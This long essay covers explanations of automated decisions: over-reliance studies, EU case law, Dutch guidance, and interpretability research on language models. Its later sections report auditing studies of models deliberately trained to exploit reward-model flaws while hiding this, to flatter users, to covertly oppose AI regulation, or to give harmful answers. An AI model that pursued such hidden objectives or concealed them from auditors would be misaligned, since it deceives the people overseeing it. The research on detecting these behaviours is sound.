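Some explanations let people check the answer. If a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number, most people will have to trust it. If it also reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm this in seconds. A wrong pair of factors would be just as easy to catch, so this explanation should lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

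The saving in effort matters because accepting advice without checking is often sensible. Suppose that one piece of advice in five is wrong, and that correcting a mistake later takes 30 minutes. A check that always catches the mistake then saves six minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes one minute but not if it takes 15. On this view, people who ignore an explanation may have judged that studying it would take more time than it saved. Biswas and Lin (2026) summarise earlier experiments similarly in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, writing that the value of explanations depends on the effort involved.

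This reply is partly convincing, but many important decisions can't be checked the way a factorization can, by multiplying the two factors. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only years later, and a judge may never find out whether a defendant told the truth. An explanation can still help by pointing to a fact that someone can check, as MYCIN did when it told doctors which of their own answers it had used. This lets people catch wrong facts, but it doesn't help them catch a bad inference from correct ones.

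Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as having people make their own decision before they see the AI's. These reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation alone. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably pick a less effective one. Deciding first also doesn't eliminate over-reliance. Everyone in the loan experiment did so, and the groups with explanations still accepted at least 85% of the wrong advice.

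Everyday chatbots seem to give users little that they can easily check. Biswas and Lin analysed conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. These included 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot's answer appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of these cases, but it included a written web address in only 1.33%. The saved records may have lost some links that users could see on screen, but probably not enough to account for the whole gap.

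Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. In the other cases, they may not have been over-relying on the chatbot, because many of the answers were presumably right and the records don't show whether people checked them elsewhere. Some of the checks were weak, such as asking the same chatbot whether it was sure. Biswas and Lin cite some experiments in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even when the sources gave the claims little support.

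### The wrong thing to measure

Another reply is that trust should never have been the goal. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and her colleagues, who write that interpretable models "could also engender distrust" and simply let users decide whether to trust them. A successful explanation of a bad model would then lower trust, and would count as a failure in any study that defined success as higher trust. Ribeiro's husky experiment would fail by that definition, because the explanations led most of the students who had trusted a bad classifier to stop trusting it.

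The loan experiment supports this reply. The group with the language model gave the AI slightly lower trust ratings than the other groups with explanations, although the difference could be due to chance. It also accepted wrong advice most often, so the questionnaires alone would not have identified the group with the most serious over-reliance.

But changing the measure doesn't establish that explanations improve trust. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly. Interventions such as explanations improved it in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. The reply is a good reason to discount the Dublin figures and the correlation of 0.20, but a much weaker reason to discount Haag's results, which come from decisions rather than feelings. It doesn't apply to the loan experiment's acceptance rates.

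The claim may be most likely to hold for people who know the subject. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, who often can't recognise a bad reason. Someone judging loans for the first time knows far less about lending than the people who exposed the asthma rule knew about medicine. Experts also use the same program for months and can learn where it tends to go wrong, which is hard to do in an experiment with ten loan applications.

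## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) on how much a company must tell people about automated decisions that affect them.

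This customer needed reasons so that she could dispute a decision about herself, whereas the people in the loan experiment needed them to decide whether to follow a program's advice.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A company may use such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

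The Court had already held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. This applies even if the agency only supplies the score and the phone operator decides whether to offer a contract.

### A good score and a refusal

The customer, identified in the judgment only as CK, went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It had already given her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at the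 score.

That ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused. It decided that the company had already complied, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what she should be told.

The expert's list included the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

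The Vienna court had good reason to want the explanation checked. The information CK had received showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation was easy to understand, but it apparently described a different score from the one used to refuse her the contract.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what makes information "meaningful" under the GDPR. The regulation's official translations use words with different meanings. The Dutch word is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant" and the Polish to "important", while the English and German words can also mean "intelligible". The Court of Justice decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

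The court ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data, concisely and in a form they can understand. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. Describing how such scores usually work, or explaining a score that the operator never used, would not meet this requirement.

A complex formula may be perfectly faithful and still fail as an explanation, because someone who cannot follow it can't tell what counted against them or what to dispute. The Court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason. It also ruled that having a complicated system does not excuse a company from the duty to explain.

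The judgment doesn't forbid companies from disclosing a formula, and an expert helping CK might well want one. But it doesn't fully answer one of the Vienna court's questions, whether information is meaningful only if the person can check that it is true. The Court pointed out that CK has a separate right to check her personal data, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the two results. She can therefore find out whether the company had the wrong address for her, but it is much harder for her to check whether the company really used the address the way it says it did.

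Trade secrets make checking harder still. An Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country cannot generally rule out access in advance. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

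CK can demand an account of the system without first finding a fault in it, unlike the sub-postmasters, who faced a presumption that the computer was working. But when the Court of Justice gave its judgment, she had already held a final ruling in her favour for more than five years, and the court left the Vienna court to decide her case.

### Three true answers

The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough to comply. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a small example shows why it is attractive and how much it can leave out.

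Suppose that a phone company approves anyone who scores at least 100 on this (invented) formula:

$$s = 4x_1 + 6x_2 - 12x_3$$

Here $x_1$ is monthly income in hundreds of euros, $x_2$ is the number of years at the current address, and $x_3$ is the number of missed payments in the past two years. An applicant earns €2,200 a month, moved in two years ago and has missed one payment. Her score is

$$4 \times 22 + 6 \times 2 - 12 \times 1 = 88$$

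She is 12 points short. If only one factor changes, dividing 12 by its weight gives the change she needs.

| What would have been different | Income | Address | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88 | 12 | −12 | 88 |
| €300 more income a month | 100 | 12 | −12 | 100 |
| Two more years at the address | 88 | 24 | −12 | 100 |
| No missed payment | 88 | 12 | 0 | 100 |

"You would have been approved if you had earned €300 more" is true, and so are the other two answers, but they are useful for different things. If she wants the phone, the answer about income gives her something to aim for. If the missed payment is a mistake in the records, she needs the last answer, because the answer about income would give her no reason to look for the mistake.

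A company could try to be neutral by always reporting the smallest change, but it would need a way to compare euros with years. One common approach is to divide each change by how much customers typically differ on that measure. If they typically differ by €1,000 in income, five years in time at an address and one missed payment, the three changes come to 0.3, 0.4 and 1, so the company reports the income change. If incomes typically differ by only €500, the income figure doubles to 0.6 and the company reports the address change instead, even though the customer's situation is the same.

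Changing two things at once can be smaller still. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in income and address, measured in those typical differences of €1,000 and five years. An extra €1,000 is worth 40 points and an extra five years 30, so she needs $40a + 30b = 12$. The solution with the smallest straight-line distance, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, is

$$a = \frac{12 \times 40}{40^2+30^2} = 0.192 \qquad b = \frac{12 \times 30}{40^2+30^2} = 0.144$$

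This means €192 more a month and about nine more months at the address, a distance of 0.24. It is the smallest change by this measure, but probably the least helpful answer of the four, because it is harder to remember and half of it is just waiting.

A company can also pick the answer that suits it. Suppose the formula gives 12 extra points to people in certain districts, and the applicant lives elsewhere. Her score is still 88, and a fourth true answer is that she would have been approved if she lived in one of those districts. A company worried about accusations of discrimination would prefer to give the answer about her income.

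*Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, describes a similar case in Finland, where a computer rejected a man's loan application. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A higher income might also have been enough. If the lender had told him only that, he might never have learned that his sex and mother tongue counted against him.

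So one counterfactual is unlikely to meet the Court's test, which is whether people can understand which of their data the company used. For a score this simple, the first row of the table and the weights would be a better answer, because they are short and let the customer work out every counterfactual herself. With hundreds of interacting factors, no such row exists, so a company would have to list the data it used and give several counterfactuals, including any that involve sex, language or district.

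### Models that may be too opaque to use

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidance on how to meet the duty. Under the draft, companies must always give a general explanation, usually before any decision. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), people who ask can also get a personal explanation, which covers the data used, the weight of each factor and intermediate results such as scores.

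The AP sorts models by how easily people can follow them. Its simple examples include a formula for house prices in Groningen that starts at €100,000 and adds €5,000 for each square metre. Small decision trees are also easy to follow. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* notes that people can trace every step of a decision tree for loans, from the applicant's income and credit history to the result. For larger models, the AP discusses counterfactuals and feature attributions from tools such as LIME and SHAP. It warns that companies may have to add other information, because a study found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough.

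Opaque models are the hardest to explain, and the AP thinks no technique is good enough yet. A company that wants to use one has to establish beforehand whether it can explain the decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that companies using such models for these decisions are unlikely to meet their obligations.

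The draft also rejects asking a language model to explain its own decision. In the AP's example, reported by PPC Land, a model asked for the square root of 9 answers "3" and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not describe how the model produced it.

The AP is right about this, but its line between models that companies can make transparent and opaque models looks less firm than the draft implies. Anyone who can run a model can find counterfactuals by changing the inputs, even if nobody understands how the model works internally, and the Court of Justice accepted that counterfactuals might be enough for a credit profile. They could probably be enough for a neural network with 11 inputs about income and debts. A language model that reads an applicant's letter is much harder to explain this way, because there are endless ways to reword a letter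 and a change that reverses the decision may mean nothing to the applicant.

The draft also gives some much simpler advice. It tells companies not to write sentences like "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and, citing an Amsterdam court, to avoid words such as "may" and "possibly". It also suggests that people who know which factors count will file fewer pointless objections. That would be a benefit, but in the Dublin experiment explanations also made people less inclined to appeal, and a company has little reason to check whether the lost objections were pointless.

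The consultation ended on 26 May, and the AP planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a conference workshop. Guidance alone will not help people who don't know their rights, and in an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for a human to intervene. Companies may not know the rules either. ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* reported in October that the AP had checked a sample of debt collectors and saw a real chance that some were unknowingly making banned, fully automated decisions.

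### The Uber fine

The AP also fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for blocking drivers' accounts by computer. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, the fine was imposed because Uber's systems, with no human involved, suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

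Uber disputes this. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. That number covers one year and one of the two grounds, while the case covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed, according to the AP, cited in Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*, and courts often reduce or overturn fines of this kind.

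The fine is weaker evidence about the right to an explanation than its size suggests. Reuters reports that the AP also faulted Uber for not informing drivers adequately, but the main charge was that no human took part in the decisions. A company could avoid that charge by having an employee review each case, but the driver might still get no useful reasons. An earlier fine for failing to inform drivers, in December 2023, was €10 million.

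### Has the AI Act's right begun?

Companies that involve a person in a decision may avoid the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases by giving people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this right covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output.

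It is unclear whether the right already applies. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for credit assessment now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The amended list of dates in the EU AI Act's *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the list doesn't mention it, so on a plain reading the right began on 2 August as planned. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the first of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 applies to none of them before then. The plain reading seems slightly better,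 because legislators who wanted to delay the right could have listed it. A customer in CK's position loses little either way, since she can rely on the GDPR. But if the bank's argument is right, people whose cases a human decided with a computer's help would have to wait.

### Reasons that help the wrong people

Explanations also have a cost for security. Anything that helps an honest customer understand a system may help someone else to cheat it.

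In the credit example, a customer who learns that a missed payment lowers her score by 12 points may start paying on time, which is what the company wants. Another customer learns that each year at an address adds six points, and lies about when she moved in. The company can catch the lie by checking addresses, which it would have to do anyway because anyone can guess that lenders like customers who stay at one address.

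Fraud detection is a harder case. Uber's systems looked for drivers who took needless detours to inflate the fare. A driver who knows how long a detour must be before the system flags it can stay just below that length. But an honest driver who has lost his income only needs to know which trip looked suspicious and why, so that he can point out, for example, that the road was closed. A company can often tell him this without revealing the limit.

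The Dutch draft is similar. A concrete and demonstrable risk of cheating, or a genuine trade secret, can justify giving a shorter explanation but never refusing to explain. The company must also tell people that it has left something out, and why. This is sensible, though a person who learns only that the explanation is incomplete can't judge whether the missing part matters.

Competitors can use explanations too. The three answers in the table show that the company treats €300 a month, two years at an address and one missed payment as equal. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues found that some explanations let an outsider copy a model with far fewer questions than answers alone. The risk depends heavily on how many questions a person can ask. A customer who asks once about her own refusal learns very little about the model, but a website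 that explains unlimited made-up applications may reveal all of it. The company can therefore protect itself by limiting the number of requests, without depriving CK of anything.

An explanation can also compromise other customers' privacy. If it cites similar cases, it may identify the people in them, and Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that even some feature attributions can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would disclose other people's credit ratings directly. Sending it to a court instead of to CK is a good solution, provided the court has someone who can interpret it.

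All these risks come from explanations that reveal too much, but a dishonest company can also give a false explanation that makes its model look harmless. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex, yet both tools produced innocent-looking explanations for them. A regulator that relied on those explanations would have cleared the models.

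Counterfactuals are harder to fake because they can be tested. If the company claims that €300 more income would have been enough, an inspector can submit the same application with that change and check whether it is accepted. But this test only catches false answers, so a company that gives true answers about income and never mentions the district would still pass.

To catch selective answers, an inspector needs the model and a record of real decisions, preferably one the company cannot edit afterwards. The record is needed because a company could show the inspector one model and use another on its customers. No court has found that Dun & Bradstreet deceived CK, and a mix-up between two scores could have produced the same contradiction. Either way, comparing the score in her explanation with the one the phone operator received would have revealed the contradiction.

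## Claude's replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. This fault is a useful test of whether knowing the reasons behind a mistake helps people repair a large neural network. Nobody could print out the rule that caused it, as they could with MYCIN, or see it on a chart, as they could with the pneumonia model's asthma fault.

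Anthropic's researchers investigated the wrong-language replies while checking the model before release, and found a likely cause in the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how they did this with their own tool, which turns a network's internal numbers into English text.

### From a Russian answer to the training data

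One of the Russian answers came after an English message that mentioned vodka, but the word does not seem to have caused the switch to Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The tool's output also mentioned Russian for the part of the message before "vodka". Language models like Claude process text from left to right, so a word cannot affect the numbers computed for earlier words.

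The researchers then compared five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often each language was mentioned in the tool's output. Mentions of the eventual answer's language appeared well before the answer began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool was not just producing the names of foreign languages at random.

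The output suggested the model was reacting to faint and misleading signs that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected that it had learned to do this from faulty examples. During fine-tuning, developers train a model on prompts paired with the answers they want. If someone translates a Russian prompt into English but leaves the answer in Russian, the model learns to answer an English question in Russian. With enough such pairs in several languages, a model does better in training if it picks up traces of the original language that survive translation, perhaps a place name or an odd turn of phrase. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

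This is good evidence, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had worked out what the bad pairs would look like before they found them. It is weaker than the evidence from the newsgroup repair, where Ribeiro and colleagues retrained their program and tested it on new web pages. The champagne test ruled out one explanation but did not test the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues settled on, and they do not report retraining Claude without the bad pairs to see whether the wrong-language answers stopped.

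### Turning activations into text and back

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers of calculation. For each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A natural language autoencoder takes the list from one token at one layer and describes it in a few short paragraphs.

It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers from it. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activations:

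$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which means that training makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to a close reconstruction.

To measure how close the autoencoder gets, researchers compare its error with the error from guessing the average activations every time. If guessing gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the score is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

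The tool generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes, which makes it impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Why a close reconstruction can come from a false description

The formula requires only that the reconstructor can decode the description, which doesn't have to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers avoided this by first training both models on summaries written by another Claude model, so that the verbaliser started out writing ordinary English.

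Descriptions in ordinary English could still hide a private code. To test for one, researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was apparently using the plain meaning of the text.

But the plain meaning of a description is often wrong in its details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, includes a description that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the original text. For a passage about Korean history, the tool named a royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Training may penalize such a mistake very little, because naming another chronicle from the same dynasty can still lead the reconstructor to nearly the right numbers.

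Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the difference was too noisy to be used to check whether a particular claim was true, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. They therefore look for general themes, and trust a specific claim more if it recurs at several tokens.

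Anyone can catch an invented quotation by looking at the original text, but a claim about what the model was inferring is much harder to check. Because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, it might add its own inferences. Even an accurate description of the activations does not show that they affected the answer.

The best way to check the tool's descriptions is to change the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a hungry animal that grabs a carrot, and the tool's description suggested that it would end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending on "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and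 some of the verses were strange, but the effect would be unlikely if the verbaliser had invented its description at random.

### A game with a hidden objective

Planted faults are a fairer test than a single success because the right answer is known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learned reward models rate highly. A reward model is a program that imitates human ratings and scores a model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes with chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47, and it also exploited the other five. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

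Four teams who knew none of this then had to find out what was wrong with the model.

| Team | What it had access to | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internals and training data | A feature in a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Internals and training data | Odd behaviour, then a sparse autoencoder feature | 31 |
| 3 | Internals and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Trick prompts, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
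| 4 | Queries to the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a small number of features, each ideally representing one recognisable concept. A researcher in New York used one to solve the game in 90 minutes, before most of the team's California members were awake.

This result is less of a success for reading internals than it looks, because all three successful teams found their answer in documents about the invented flaws, which made up one in 10,000 of the items in the training text they received. Team 3 also had access to the model's internals, but it only queried the model and searched the data. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that an ordinary search for documents with a similar meaning, using the New York researcher's prompt, was just as good at finding these documents. The sparse autoencoder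 did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, because its features included some about flaws in reward models, while a search for similar documents found only more recipes.

Access to training data is therefore the most likely reason the teams' results differed, but the game had only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, so it can't confirm this. Marks and colleagues think Team 4 could have succeeded with queries alone, since Team 3 had drawn out the key words with trick prompts, without using any data.

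Anthropic later gave the same problem to an automated auditor. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for reading the model's internals. The autoencoder helped, but the auditor still failed most of the time.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

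A single model can suit a particular tool by luck, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that showed it or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

An automated investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end, and succeeded if any was right. In the results published in March, it succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation and more than 50% of the time with the best methods, which also only queried the model. A later version of Sheshadri and colleagues' paper reports 35.5% for ordinary conversation and 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% for the three best methods.

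Those three methods use a helper model to write many different prompts. One behaviour was to praise Anthropic researchers extravagantly while treating everyone else normally, so an investigator would not usually see it without claiming to work there. But when the helper got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator sent the model those messages and saw the praise.

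Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped mainly on easier targets. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, five such tools (not including natural language autoencoders) raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Some individual effects were much larger than these averages. In one group of models, the investigator never detected opposition to AI regulation through ordinary conversation, but detected it 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

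Some of the weakness came from how the investigator used its tools. It often tried a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as the answer. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable model might have got better results with the same tools.

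### Predicting what would change an answer

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and studied faults that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. Another model then makes different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

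In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a short piece of code with a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

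Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. Language models read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some of them could also use a tool that read Gemma's activations. The scores below use the same scale as those for the pneumonia models, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

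| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result is more credible because three of the paper's four authors also helped develop the natural language autoencoder.

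The tools changed the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better, but they also misled the predictors. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. When the predictor didn't have those descriptions, it noticed where the name came from.

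The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. The descriptions that the predictor had read stated that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only three of these cases (0.6%).

### How both results can hold

The wrong-language diagnosis and the CHIVE scores do not contradict each other, partly because they concern different questions. CHIVE is about which part of a prompt a behaviour depends on. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what in the training data had produced a bad habit, which is outside CHIVE's scope by design.

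The wrong-language fault was also unusually easy to spot in the activations, because "Russian" stands out in the description of an English message that contains nothing Russian. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because they, too, often show up in activations as a concept missing from the prompt. In the randomNum case, the cause was two words that were already visible, so a description that mentioned them added little.

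The value of a lead also depends on whether people can check it before acting on it. Suppose a tool points to the right cause for ten faults in 100, to a wrong cause for another ten, and gives nothing useful for the rest. Someone who has to act on its output without checking gains nothing on average, but someone who can check each lead quickly keeps the ten good ones and loses a little time on the others. The predictors in CHIVE could not run the experiment they were predicting, while Anthropic's researchers could check their lead by searching the training data for the bad pairs.

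This defence of the tool is weaker because the lead was fairly easy to find without it. Karvonen and colleagues described the wrong-language fault to two older Claude models, leaving out the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the cause, mistranslated training pairs, first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 listed it first in three attempts and among its top three guesses in six. Both models' training data ended before the autoencoder paper came out, so they could not have remembered the answer.

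So the researchers might have found the bad pairs without reading any activations. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the people who wrote the description already knew the cause and may have included the details that mattered. Someone would also have to narrow down the five guesses, and seeing "Russian" before "vodka" was a good reason to look at the training data first, but nobody has shown that the autoencoder was necessary.

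In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" until the tools perform better. They also point out that most published case studies of this kind do not compare using the tool with just reading the conversation. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the tool contributed.

### Taking out the bad examples

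Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran the retraining test that is missing from the wrong-language case. They studied OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have published its training data. It refused some harmful requests when they came alone, but complied in 7.63% of attempts when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Before the last stage of training, it almost never did this.

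That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that produced the fault and subtracted the activations for a refusal from those for a harmful answer. The average of these differences is a list of numbers $v$ that represents the change in behaviour. They made a similar list $v_d$ for each training pair $d$ by subtracting the activations for the worse answer from those for the better one, then ranked the pairs by

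$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v \cdot v_d}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

The score is close to 1 if the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the fault, 0 if the two are unrelated, and close to −1 if the pair pushes it in the opposite direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a dubious request and the other refused.

They then repeated the last stage of training, either without the 30,000 top-ranked pairs or with the labels "better" and "worse" swapped on those pairs. For comparison, they also chose pairs at random, by a standard method based on how each pair would adjust the model (its gradient), and by asking a language model how toxic the answers were. These are the rates of harmful answers on 120 prompts from real users:

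| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Pairs removed | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activations | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Retraining the model gave much better evidence of a repair than finding suspicious data did, because the retrained model behaved better on prompts that weren't used to choose the pairs. Removing pairs cut the fault by 63%, and swapping labels cut it by 78%. Some of the 78% reduction didn't depend on finding the right pairs, since swapping labels at random also reduced the fault. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%.

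Toxicity ratings could also find the bad pairs. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the rate of harmful answers was 3.48% using the ratings and 5.13% using activations. The activation method's clearer advantages were that it kept improving as they removed more pairs and that it cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for the ratings.

Someone still has to decide which answers are wrong. Goodfire's own account of the work, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, summarises some of the pairs. One of the highest-ranked rewarded a poem mocking a public figure's looks, while one of the lowest-ranked rewarded a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Many people would call that refusal the real mistake. After the repairs, the model also refused harmless requests slightly more often, although it did so after random changes too.

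This method gives the developers a list of examples instead of a reason in words like the natural language autoencoder's. They can read the examples, remove them and measure what happens. The method requires the training data and a copy of the model from before the fault appeared. Xiao and Aranguri write that they tested one fault in one family of models because no other recent and competitive open model came with both.

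## Language models that leave out their real reasons

Asking a language model for its reasons takes much less work than reading its activations. Many models also write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so their reasons may already be written down before anyone asks.

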